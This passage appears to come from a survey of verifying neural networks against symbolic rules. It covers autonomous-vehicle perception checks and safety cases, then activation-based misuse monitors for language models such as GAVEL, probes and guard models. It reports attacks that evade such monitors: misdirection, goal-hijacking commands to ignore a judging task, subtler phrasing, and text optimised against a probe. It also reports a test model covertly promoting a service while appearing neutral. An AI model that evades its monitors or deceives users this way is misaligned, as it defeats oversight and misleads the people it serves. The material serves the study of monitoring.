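The traffic-sign proofs would be more convincing with a check for vacuous satisfaction, because a specification network that never recognises a sign satisfies the rule with every f. Xie and colleagues don't report such a check or the accuracy of their specification networks. They think the rule was easy to satisfy because the pictures had low resolution.

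Errors in g limit a proof of this kind in two ways. The proof doesn't cover stop signs that g misses, just as the motorway proof didn't cover bends that the classifier missed. And if g mistakes something else for a stop sign, f may break the rule by responding correctly. The second problem is worse in a proof than in a test, because the program searches all possible pictures and a single disagreement makes the proof fail. A specification network that is wrong about one picture in a million can make a proof impossible even if f is perfect.

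Xie and colleagues added an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its input, to keep the search away from meaningless pictures. It reproduces pictures like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a rule can exempt pictures with a large reproduction error. They tried this with the requirement that a network be confident when it recognises a digit. The counterexamples had looked like random noise, but adding the autoencoder made them look more like digits, which makes them more useful to an engineer. The networks still failed the requirement. The result also depends on which pictures the autoencoder reproduces well.

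### Leaving the network out of the proof

Some safety requirements can be checked without a second network because they concern the whole vehicle's behaviour. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it, and a controller uses these estimates to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

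They left TaxiNet out of the analysis. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movements as a system with a limited number of states, let the estimates take any values at all, and had a program work out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. The result is the *weakest assumption*, the least that one has to demand of the missing part. If M is the controller and aircraft, N any camera and network that might be attached to them, and P the safety requirement, the weakest assumption A satisfies

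M with N meets P if and only if N meets A.

In the coarsest version, there are nine possible estimates, each combining a position (left, centre or right) with a heading (straight, left or right). The assumption allows many errors. If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong about the position or heading. A tester with labelled images can use such assumptions to look for the errors that endanger the aircraft and ignore the others.

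Because the aircraft's true position is never known for certain, Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed an assumption that refers only to TaxiNet's estimates. It is stricter than the first because it must keep the aircraft safe whatever its true position. A monitor with seven states can check it, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states. With 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute. If the model describes the aircraft's movements correctly and TaxiNet's estimates stay within the sequences the assumption permits, the aircraft meets both safety requirements. This guarantee applies to the aircraft's true position, and it requires neither TaxiNet's activations nor an assumption that its estimates are accurate.

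However, the monitor often interrupts the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and calculated how likely its estimates were to leave the permitted sequences. As journeys got longer, this probability approached 1 for both versions of the network they examined, although it grew much more slowly for the more accurate one. Some errors were common. In the figures they give, when an aircraft was left of the centre band, the network placed it inside the band 68 per cent of the time.

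The estimates alone would be much less help with a pedestrian detector, because it gives the same output when the road is empty as when it has overlooked somebody. To keep pedestrians safe in both cases, an assumption would have to forbid the report "nobody there" whenever the car is moving fast enough to hurt someone. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that for some systems no assumption about the estimates alone can ensure safety. To detect an overlooked pedestrian, the monitor needs another source of information, such as a laser scanner, a second network or an inner layer of the detector.

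### What kind of access does a verifier need?

In one sense, the verifier in Xie and colleagues' method doesn't look inside the network it examines, because it doesn't interpret any activation as a concept, but it does use all of the network's weights.

| Method | What it needs from the network | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about output labels | Outputs | The outputs agree with one another |
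| Correcting the outputs | Outputs, and permission to change them | The same, guaranteed |
| Simulation | Runs on chosen scenes | Factual compliance in the simulated scenes tried |
| Scene-graph monitor | The same sensor data, and the commands | Commands fit the rules as far as the graph is right |
| Specification network | All weights | Agreement with the second network on every input in a set |
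| Assumptions about estimates | Outputs, and a model of the vehicle | The vehicle is safe while the estimates stay within bounds |

Defenders of internal concepts can reply that checking rules from outside the network takes a lot of work, since somebody has to label pictures, build a simulator, train a second network or model the vehicle. A concept model needs few labels and little computing time, whereas UniAD is too slow for the rates that a real car requires. How much this matters depends on the rule. For example, a company that already owns a good simulator can test the limb rule in it with little extra work.

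A stronger reply is that none of these methods directly shows why an output was right. The kerbside detector, which relies on kerbs, agrees with a specification network on every pedestrian beside a kerb. Proofs over all images would also cover pedestrians elsewhere, but they are infeasible for a detector of realistic size. Tests on simulated scenes can reveal the reliance on kerbs if the tester thinks to remove them, but they can't show whether the detector uses its internal representation of an arm.

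In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that outside auditors need to look inside AI systems. These auditors can often only send inputs and read outputs. With access to weights, activations and gradients, the paper argues, they can mount stronger attacks, interpret the system more thoroughly and retrain it to see what it is capable of. With access to training data and documentation, they can also design better tests and scrutinise how developers built the system.

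Part of this also applies to checking rules. An attack that uses gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, will usually find a pedestrian the detector misses faster than blind search does. The attack needs the network's weights but not a readout for the concept "arm". Access to the training data also helps. An engineer who wants to train a specification network on different pictures has to know which pictures the original network was trained on, and looking through them might show that nearly all the pedestrians stood beside kerbs. Only the argument about interpretation supports using internal concepts specifically, and it applies mainly to mechanistic compliance.

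Their conclusion also concerns a different task, auditing for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, where inputs and outputs alone may give few hints of where to look. With a written rule, the verifier knows what to look for. If a tester finds a stop sign that the car drove past without stopping, the car's inputs and outputs are enough to prove the breach. They can't rule out breaches in untested scenes, but neither can reading concepts from the activations, unless a proof accompanies it.

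### Which overlooked people can each method find?

An outside detector has one clear advantage over an internal readout, which is that it works from the original image. It can recognise a dark sleeve at dusk even if the sleeve left no trace in the first detector's activations.

A separate second detector can still make the same mistakes as the first. Two networks that use the same camera both suffer when low sun shines into the lens, and two networks trained on similar pictures may both struggle with people in wheelchairs. Some scenes are also hard in themselves. On average, the monitor using UniAD prevented none of Interfuser's infractions. It would have prevented most of them if UniAD had seen most red lights and its misses had been unrelated to Interfuser's. UniAD may have missed too many lights to help any system much, or it may have missed the same ones as Interfuser, and we can't tell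 which from the averages. Different training data and a different design make shared errors less likely, and a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, may help more.

The readout might work better than a separate detector when the original detector draws its box around only the pedestrian's torso. The original detector's early layers register the pedestrian's arm, perhaps because its manufacturer trained it on far more pictures than anyone could afford for a second network. A cheap outside detector could miss the arm.

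A fair comparison would run the outside detector and the readout on the same overlooked pedestrians. Suppose that, out of 200, the detector finds 130 and the readout marks an arm on 90. If 80 of those 90 are among the 130, the readout adds only 10 people. If only 30 are, it adds 60. None of the experiments described here reports this overlap. Whether a car should carry one check or both depends on it and on how often each would make the car brake unnecessarily.

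## Do rule checks on internal concepts work for language models?

A company that wants to stop its chatbot from writing phishing emails also has to choose between internal readouts and an outside detector. It can attach concept models to the language model's activations and apply rules to their readouts, or it can have a second program read the conversation. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works on the activations.

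Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and compute activations for each token in every layer. GAVEL classifies these activations while the model generates text and raises an alarm when the concepts it detects match a forbidden pattern. GAVEL is a runtime monitor and doesn't prove anything about conversations that haven't taken place, although the V in its name stands for "verification".

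### The phishing rule

Rozenfeld and colleagues defined 23 concepts, which they call *cognitive elements*. These include instructions to the user ("click", "send"), tasks ("create content", "build trust"), behaviours ("threaten", "masquerade as human") and topics ("taxation", "personal information"). Each rule describes a kind of misuse as a combination of elements. The rule for a tax scam, for instance, combines "threaten" with "taxation". The rules are meant to avoid the false alarms of broader detectors. A detector trained on hate speech may flag a harmless conversation about ethnic cultures, whereas a rule can require hostility as well as the topic. Engineers can also write new rules from existing elements without retraining the detector.

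The phishing rule is

CreateContent ∧ (Click ∨ Provide ∨ PersonalInformation)

Suppose a user asks for a text message that seems to come from a parcel company. As the model writes the opening words, the detector's score for "create content" passes its threshold, and GAVEL records that element as present. A few tokens later, the model writes a request to follow a link, and the score for "click" passes its threshold too. Both parts of the formula are now true, so the rule fires. GAVEL can then stop the model, replace its answer or alter its activations, although Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection.

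The formula has no term for deception, so a charity's newsletter with a donation link satisfies it, as does a fake parcel notice. Similarly, the rule against election propaganda combines "create content" with "electoral politics", which also describes a neutral article about how votes are counted.

The elements don't have to occur together, either. GAVEL records every element it finds within a window of tokens, and in most of the experiments the window covered the whole conversation. A user who asks for an article about gardening and later for help with a printer could set off the phishing rule when the model explains which button to click.

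### Telling the model what to think about

The detector learns each element from about 300 short texts written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. For "threaten", the texts are threatening sentences. Rozenfeld and colleagues gave each sentence to the monitored model with an instruction of the form "Think about making threats while revising the following", and recorded the model's activations for the tokens it wrote in reply.

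They took the activations from the attention part of each layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens. The rules detected 95.5 per cent of misuse conversations on average with these activations, compared with 82.3 per cent with activations from the MLP part, which processes each token separately. More than half of that difference came from one category, racism, where detection rose from 31 to 100 per cent.

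The detector for "threaten" might have learned to recognise when threats are the subject, rather than when the model is making one. Every token it was trained on follows an instruction that names threats, and attention could carry information about those words into later tokens. The detector can't have learned only to recognise the instruction, because GAVEL still works on test conversations that don't contain it. But if it learned to recognise the subject, it would also respond to a police leaflet that advises people who have received threats.

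An engineer could test this by telling the model to think about threats while revising a cake recipe. If the detector reported a threat, it would be responding to the instruction. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't report such a test, but they show that the elements were easier to classify when the instruction named the concept than when it only asked for a revision. If the examples used for that comparison also came from prompts that named the concept, the name alone could explain the improvement.

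GAVEL was trained only on English texts, but it detected 86 to 98 per cent of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin in the four categories tested, and raised false alarms in at most 2 per cent of harmless conversations. This suggests that it does more than match English words.

The detector is also much larger than the concept models used on images. It is a recurrent network that processes the activations in sequence, five tokens at a time, and takes up about 150 megabytes of memory. A classifier that large may partly recognise threats itself, and a control task with random labels would help show how much it does.

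### How often the rules were right

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, mainly on the language model Mistral-7B. For each kind, GPT-4.1 generated 150 conversations that contained the misuse and 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. The researchers used 50 of the misuse conversations to set thresholds. The table gives averages over the nine kinds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse detected and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

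| Monitor | What it reads | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| One classifier for all nine misuses | Activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| CAST | Activations | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The second row is the most informative comparison, because that classifier reads the same kind of activations but learned each misuse as a whole instead of its elements. It raised false alarms in 35 per cent of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL raised almost none. However, the classifier was trained only on misuse, so it learned to distinguish phishing from racism but not from ordinary email, and false alarms were to be expected. GAVEL needed no harmless examples either, which saves work, but a company that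 has them would presumably use them. Even so, harmless examples do not guarantee few false alarms. Legilimens, another activation monitor, was trained on 9,000 harmless dialogues and still flagged 70 per cent of the related harmless conversations, although it ran on an older model.

GAVEL did less well on conversations unrelated to the nine misuses. It raised false alarms in 8.8 per cent of a collection of ordinary exchanges with an assistant, compared with 3 per cent for the classifier. On a second collection, of everyday dialogues, GAVEL's rate was only 0.8 per cent. The long window may be partly responsible for the 8.8 per cent rate. If the detector wrongly detects "click" at one token in 10,000, independently each time, it has an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 2,000 tokens.

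The reported rates also vary within the paper. For online shopping scams, the false-alarm rate is 0, 4 or 14 per cent, depending on the table. Another test used conversations from other researchers' datasets, with elements and rules written by an automated tool. GAVEL detected 91 to 98 per cent of three kinds of harmful content but only 76 per cent of phishing. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for this test.

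They also asked GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, to judge the text of the conversations using the definitions behind the rules. It did as well as GAVEL on ordinary misuse. They then tried three attacks. Misdirection surrounds the harmful text with harmless chatter, goal hijacking inserts commands to ignore the judging task, and evasion has the model phrase everything more subtly. The table shows the percentage of misuse detected, averaged over the nine kinds.

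| Conversations | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 | 94 |
| Misdirection | 94 | 23 |
| Goal hijacking | 94 | 56 |
| Evasion | 95 | 84 |

Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that activation monitoring is necessary to reveal what a model is really doing. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two monitors differ in more than whether they read activations or text. GAVEL classifies a few tokens at a time and keeps the results, so unrelated text can't dilute the evidence. A text classifier that examined each passage separately might resist misdirection equally well. Goal hijacking works only on a judge that follows instructions, which many text classifiers don't. None of the attacks targeted GAVEL's own detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get a model to do harm without activating the relevant elements, and leave this to future work.

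GPT-4 flagged 30 per cent of harmless conversations about elections when it was given the definitions, and none without them. GAVEL flagged about 1 per cent. GPT-4 may have misapplied the definitions, but the rule, read literally, does cover a lot of harmless political writing. GAVEL's few false alarms therefore suggest that its readouts are narrower than their labels, perhaps responding mainly to partisan text. That would make GAVEL a better monitor than its rule implies, but an auditor who read the rule wouldn't know what GAVEL actually flags.

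### Policies instead of anatomy

The rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" is a fact about bodies, so a detector that breaks it may have missed a person. A rule against phishing is a company policy, which may be badly drafted but can't be proved false by observation.

The limb rule also compares a readout with the detector's output, whereas GAVEL's rules consist entirely of readouts. If those readouts miss the request to click in the parcel message and detect neither of the alternatives, the forbidden pattern never appears and the message goes out without being flagged. The limb rule fails in the same way when its readout misses an arm.

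Checking the readouts themselves is harder for text than for images. Annotators will mostly agree on the outline of an arm in a photograph, but they would probably agree much less about which tokens in a doctor's reassuring explanation "build trust". The main results therefore concern verdicts on whole conversations. They show that a combination of readouts separates misuse from harmless talk, but not that each readout detects the concept it is named after. The phishing rule joins "click" and "provide" with "or", so it would give the same verdicts if the detector confused the two, just as a car's stop rule gives the same result if the network swaps red lights and pedestrians. The confusion would matter once somebody reused "click" in a rule without "provide", and Rozenfeld and colleagues want people to share and reuse elements in this way. Even a correct readout would not show that the model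 uses the element to produce its text.

Proving that a large language model obeys symbolic rules is not feasible for now. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters, while Mistral-7B has about seven billion.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Most activation monitors for language models use a *probe*, the field's usual word for a concept model, to detect one broad property such as harmfulness, and have no explicit rules. Early results were encouraging. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real conversations from other sources, the probes reached an average AUC above 0.91, performing about as well as medium-sized language models reading the text, with a fraction of the computation. In preliminary experiments,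 *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed both larger language models and smaller guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag unsafe text, on one safety test.

Google now uses probes to monitor misuse in versions of Gemini open to users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research that informed them. The company's researchers found that existing probe designs performed badly when moved from short inputs to long ones, so they developed new designs for long inputs and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, including attempts to evade the probes. Another framework, *AASE* (2026), extends activation monitoring to company policies.

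*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (2026) goes further, claiming that a simple linear classifier on one layer is a significantly more robust safeguard than text-based ones. How well such a classifier seems to work depends heavily on the harmless examples in the test. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* by training probes for five language models on openly harmful requests and everyday harmless ones, then applying them unchanged to 70 new pairs of requests. Each pair had a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, such as using a malicious program and analysing it during an authorised investigation.

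| Measure, range over five models | Broad test data | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests detected | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0–1% | 69–99% |

The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. It had apparently learned to recognise dangerous subjects, which was enough to separate the broad test data. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same data blocked at most 21 per cent of the harmless requests but detected only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

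The activations did contain the distinction. When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs and tested them on held-out pairs, their AUC rose to 0.980–0.995 across the three models tried. So the training examples were the main problem, as they were for the skin-cancer concept models trained on random contrasts. GAVEL's rules could help by requiring a harmful activity as well as a dangerous subject, and its few false alarms on related conversations are consistent with that. A stronger test would pair a request for a phishing email with a request for a bank's genuine security notice, which may also ask customers to click a link.

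Routine updates are another kind of change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that, unlike a text monitor, a probe depends on how a particular version of a model arranges its activations. Companies retrain their models often, and earlier work had not systematically tested whether old probes remain reliable after an update. GAVEL's training texts can be reused, but each new model needs its own detector.

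### Features that nobody labelled in advance

A probe finds only the concept it was trained to find. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Researchers, or a language model they use, then name each feature based on the texts that activate it. These features might serve as ready-made predicates for rules, though Rozenfeld and colleagues note that they take a lot of compute and may not include the concept a policy needs.

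Sparse autoencoder features have performed worse than probes in the tests so far. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question can be answered. The best feature had an accuracy of about 0.8 on familiar data, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. On new data the results varied widely, and a few features matched the probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers built on such features didn't help in the usual settings and performed poorly when the data changed. Removing features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task recovered only a small part of the lost performance. The readable features were more useful for finding dataset errors, such as wrong labels.

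### Monitors that ignore the rule

A simple program can check rules about the form of an answer from the text alone, for example by counting words or looking for a heading. Rules about meaning usually need a guard model or a general language model acting as a judge. Some of these models receive the written rule along with the case, and *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they use the rule.

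Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a rule that personal data must be deleted within 90 days, applied to a company that kept data for 400 days. A guard model correctly reports a violation, but it reports the same violation when the rule is missing or replaced with an unrelated one. They call this *rule blindness*, and their own activation probe had it too. Across 20 areas of regulation, the probe's AUC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from the wrong area. Even a classifier that only counts words reached 0.931 without the rule, so the case descriptions evidently contained enough clues to predict the answers.

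They therefore built a test in which neither the rule nor the case predicts the answer by itself. In an example adapted from theirs, the two rules are "delete the data within 90 days" and "keep the data for at least 90 days", and one company deletes after 30 days while another deletes after 400. Each company breaks one rule and obeys the other, so switching the rule reverses both verdicts. The test has 200 such groups of four rule-company pairs, and a monitor that guesses at random gets all four verdicts right in 6.25 per cent of groups.

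| Monitor | AUC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes, unchanged | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on this test | 0.67 | 11% |
| Guard models without the rule as input | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Guard model that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1% |
| Language model answering at once | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same model reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The last figure comes from only 40 of the groups, and the model had more computing time than when it answered immediately. Still, it shows that the text contains enough information to apply the rule. In a separate test, the guard model that receives the rule identified the relevant clause more than 90 per cent of the time, but changed its verdict in only 7.1 per cent of cases when a clause permitting the behaviour replaced the one forbidding it.

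This is a good argument for a system like GAVEL, which Sadhu and colleagues did not test. In such a system, a formula outside the network combines the elements, so changing the formula changes the verdict whenever the old and new versions give different results for the recorded elements. But an explicit rule fixes rule blindness only if the elements read from the network capture the facts the rule depends on. An element such as "data retention" would not help with the 90-day rule, because the system would need to extract the number of days and compare it with the limit.

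### When activations add information

As with images, the activations contain only facts that are in the model's input. Schwarz points out, for example, that a probe can't check whether the authorisation claimed in a request is real.

For some distinctions, reading activations has no measurable benefit. When Schwarz trained simple word-based classifiers on the matched pairs, they reached an AUC of about 0.95, and adding activation scores to text-based predictions didn't improve those predictions. Activations had a clear advantage after training on the broad data, because the word-based classifiers then scored only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. Activations may help most when a company lacks examples that resemble the cases it will face.

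*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for factual errors with the model's confidence in its own words, which can be measured without a probe. Confidence was the better indicator of errors in six of seven larger models. But a probe can warn of an error before the model has written anything, when other monitors have no output to read.

Activations can also help when the monitor has access to less text than the model. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested a model instructed to promote a medical service covertly while appearing to give neutral advice. GAVEL detected 73 per cent of these conversations with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and GPT-4 detected 24 per cent with no false alarms. The advice looks harmless by itself, but the instruction influences the activations. A text monitor with access to the instruction would need to infer much less.

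Attackers can also target a probe directly. Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of several answers. When they used full access to the model to optimise text against the probe, and added that text to the answers, the advantage from using the probe disappeared. They recommend it for ranking and sorting where nobody is trying to manipulate its output.

The most practical reason to use activations is that the model computes them anyway, so checking them adds little computation. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B takes per token. Google's researchers got the best accuracy with little computation by pairing probes with language models that read the text. In one such arrangement, the probe examines every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the slower language model. That model could dismiss most false alarms before they interrupted anybody,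 but it would never check the misuse that the probe missed.

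## What would count as adequate verification?

If the readout misses an arm, the limb rule never triggers, just as misuse goes unreviewed when a probe misses it. A manufacturer who relies on the rule needs to know how often the readout misses an arm.

Suppose the manufacturer claims factual compliance, meaning that in the traffic where the car will drive, the detector reports a person whenever a person's head or limb is visible. If the argument for this claim relies on concept readouts, it has to meet five conditions.

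| Condition | How it can fail | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is right | A mannequin has arms but isn't a person | Expert judgement and a review of breaches |
| The readout detects the concept whenever it is present | A dark sleeve at dusk leaves no trace in the activations | Scenes in which somebody has marked the limbs |
| The output obeys the rule whenever the readout detects the concept | The later layers lose the arm | Tests without labels, or a proof |
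| The evidence covers the operating conditions | The test scenes come from motorways and the car drives in towns | Records of where and when the car will drive |
| The car notices when it leaves those conditions | Wet snow sticks to the lens | A runtime monitor, itself tested on unfamiliar scenes |

If one condition fails, the detector may still obey the rule, but the argument no longer shows that it does.

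### A bound with two terms

Let C mean that the concept is present in the scene, R that the readout detects it, and O that the output is as the rule demands. A violation is a scene with C but without O. The readout either missed the concept in that scene or detected it, so

P(C ∧ ¬O) = P(C ∧ ¬R ∧ ¬O) + P(C ∧ R ∧ ¬O)

Leaving out a requirement can only make an event more likely. Dropping ¬O from the first term and C from the second gives

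P(violation) ≤ P(C ∧ ¬R) + P(R ∧ ¬O)

The probability of a violation is at most the probability that the concept is present but the readout does not fire, plus the probability that the readout fires and the output breaks the rule.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 scenes show a limb, and the readout misses the limb in 50 of them. In another 30 scenes, the readout signals a limb but the detector reports no person. There are then at most 80 violations in the 10,000 scenes. The true number may be lower. If the detector finds 30 of the 50 people by their faces or torsos, only 20 of the missed limbs are violations. If wing mirrors caused 20 of the 30 alarms, only 10 of those are violations, which makes 30 in total.

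Measuring the second term requires no labels, since an engineer can compare the readout with the output on every scene the test cars record. A proof can show that this term is zero for all inputs in a stated set, as the motorway proof did for bends to the right. But no proof about activations can bound the first term, because it depends on whether an arm is actually there in the street, so somebody has to mark the arms. A simulator can supply the marks, but then the bound holds only for rendered streets. In the motorway proof, the first term was γ, the share of inputs showing a bend that the classifier missed.

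Anyone who has marked the limbs in 10,000 scenes can run the detector on them and count the 30 violations directly, which makes a bound of 80 unnecessary. Checking the rule through the readout is therefore useful only if it provides something the direct count doesn't.

The readout can help protect people while the car is driving. If the car brakes whenever the readout and the output disagree, only the people missed by both remain unprotected, which in the example is 20 people instead of 30. The car would also brake unnecessarily for 20 wing mirrors.

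It may also save work after an update. Schwalbe warns that retraining can change a network's behaviour on unrelated inputs, so engineers have to repeat the whole verification each time. If they retrain only the layers after the one the concept model reads, the readouts and the first term stay the same, and they only have to check the second term again. They could instead rerun the new detector on the old marked scenes, which takes little work. But if they keep adjusting the detector until it passes the same test, passing stops being good evidence about new scenes.

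### How many scenes does it take?

Let p be the readout's miss rate, meaning the share of scenes with a visible limb in which it stays silent. The chance of seeing no miss in n independent scenes of this kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician who wants 95 per cent confidence rules out every p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

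Claiming a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 scenes without a miss. One miss raises the required number of scenes to about 4,750, and three misses raise it to about 7,750.

Only scenes with a visible limb count toward the required 3,000. If one recorded scene in ten shows a limb, the engineers have to go through about 30,000. The scenes must also be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames last 100 seconds and may show the same four pedestrians throughout.

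A low average miss rate can also hide a high one in a subgroup. If 30 of the 3,000 scenes were recorded at dusk, finding no misses among them shows only that the miss rate at dusk is below about 10 per cent. Schwalbe wants engineers to make a separate argument for each relevant attribute, such as age, occlusion and weather, and for each combination of attributes. Four attributes with three values each make 81 combinations, so testing each combination on 3,000 scenes would take 243,000 scenes.

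*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to give credit for other evidence, such as careful development or proofs of robustness. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would require the assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify such a list. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial statement of these probabilities and assumes the worst case consistent with it.

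For example, an assessor may be confident to degree θ that the miss rate is no higher than ε. In the worst case, the miss rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and barely above the permitted rate p if not. After n scenes without a miss, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If we start with 90 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, about 830 scenes are enough to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. If we start with 50 per cent confidence, we need about 3,270. The difference comes entirely from the prior confidence, so somebody has to justify the 90 per cent. Passing a rule check on internal concepts might help justify it, but Zhao and colleagues leave the interpretability branch of their argument undeveloped, and it's hard to say how many percentage points such a check should add.

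All these calculations assume that the network stays fixed and that the mix of scenes in traffic matches the mix in the test, so the last two conditions in the table can't be dropped. Zhao and colleagues call changes in that mix a major challenge for every argument based on field testing. For example, a car whose network was trained on pedestrians in summer will encounter a different mix in January, when people wear padded coats and it gets dark at five.

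### Rules that hold "usually"

The first condition, that the rule is right, is harder to meet than it looks. Schwalbe and Schels suggested deriving rules from plausibility, such as "pedestrians usually don't fly" and "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", but the formula for the limb rule omits the "usually".

An engineer might tolerate a certain share of breaches of the rule that limbs imply a person. Suppose 1,000 scenes contain limbs, and in 20 of them the limbs belong to mannequins. A perfect detector reports people in the other 980 and breaks the rule 20 times. A bad detector that reports all 20 mannequins as people but misses 20 real pedestrians also breaks the rule 20 times, so both have a breach rate of 2 per cent. Somebody has to look at the breaches to tell the detectors apart, which is not much work when there are only 20.

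Another option is to write the exception into the rule:

BodyPart ∧ ¬Mannequin → PartOfPerson

This requires a second concept model, for mannequins, whose false alarms are dangerous. If it classifies a person standing still at a bus stop as a mannequin, the rule's condition is false, so the rule is vacuously satisfied and nobody learns that the detector missed a person. A false alarm from the "arm" readout, by contrast, only makes the car brake unnecessarily.

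A rule with a weaker conclusion often works better. Schwalbe's thesis also uses the rule "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A mannequin on the pavement and a lorry with a face painted on its side are both obstacles, so a detector that reports obstacles can obey this rule. Far fewer exceptions remain, such as a reflection in a puddle. The rule also better reflects what a car should avoid, which includes mannequins.

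A tester can examine 20 breaches of a rule and set them aside, but a proof fails if the rule omits even one legitimate exception, such as a mannequin that the network correctly ignores. Engineers who want a proof therefore have to think of every exception beforehand.

### What mechanistic compliance would add

None of the five conditions concerns how the network produces its output. The kerbside detector, which detects people from kerbs and parked cars, could meet all five in a town where pedestrians stay on the pavement.

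To claim mechanistic compliance as well, a verifier would need evidence that the readout responds to arms rather than to something that accompanies them, and that changing the arm's representation changes the person box. A detector that uses limbs, faces and torsos may still draw the box after an engineer erases the arm's representation, because the face is enough. The causal test therefore needs scenes in which only the person's arm is visible.

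The 3/n limit applies here too. If the intervention has the expected effect in all 300 independent scenes tested, the network might still work differently in up to 1 per cent of such scenes.

Mechanistic compliance can't replace the other conditions. The dusk-blind detector uses limbs exactly as the rule describes and still misses the pedestrian in the dark coat. Evidence about the mechanism can support the fourth condition because it is relevant to untested scenes, but it increases confidence without lowering the bound.

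### The safety case

Safety engineers argue that a system is safe by writing a *safety case* rather than relying on a single test. Zhao and colleagues define a safety case as a comprehensive, defensible and valid justification that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment. Many engineers draw it as a diagram in goal structuring notation, with a goal at the top, such as "the detector is acceptably safe". A strategy splits that goal into smaller ones, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Feifel (2025), in a dissertation at the University of Oldenburg, still holds that safe pedestrian detection requires such a structured argument, based on verifiable evidence.

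Schwalbe and six co-authors, most of them from car manufacturers and suppliers, published a template for the part of a safety case that concerns the network itself, in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications* (2020). They turned each of Schwalbe's three types of error into a goal:

- The network performs safely on a description of its intended surroundings, both on average and in each critical subgroup.
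- It applies the logic that people assume when they draw conclusions from tests. This means that it represents the relevant concepts and reasons correctly with them.
- It remains stable under small disturbances, such as dust on the lens, a shifted camera or a deliberate attack.

In their view, a network's opacity, unlike these errors, doesn't hurt anybody directly, but it makes the safety case harder to write because inspectors can't follow the computation and testers don't know which features of a scene affect the network's output.

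Rule checks on internal concepts belong under the second goal, and Schwalbe's thesis lists them there as evidence of correct reasoning. But passing a rule check doesn't show that a network reasons correctly, since the kerbside detector passes the limb rule without doing so. A safety case that used the rule this way would also need causal tests to connect the evidence to the goal.

The template sorts evidence into three sources, which are the creation of the network, safeguards in the finished system, and verification and validation. The limb rule can appear twice, as a runtime monitor among the safeguards and as an offline check under verification. Schwalbe and co-authors conclude that verification and validation alone can't give enough confidence, because nobody can show that the test data represent an open world or how far a result generalises beyond the scene tested. They want evidence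 of every kind, but leave measuring how much each method reduces the risk to later work. An engineer can therefore use the template to see where a rule check fits, but not to decide whether a fault-detection rate of, say, 40 per cent is good enough.

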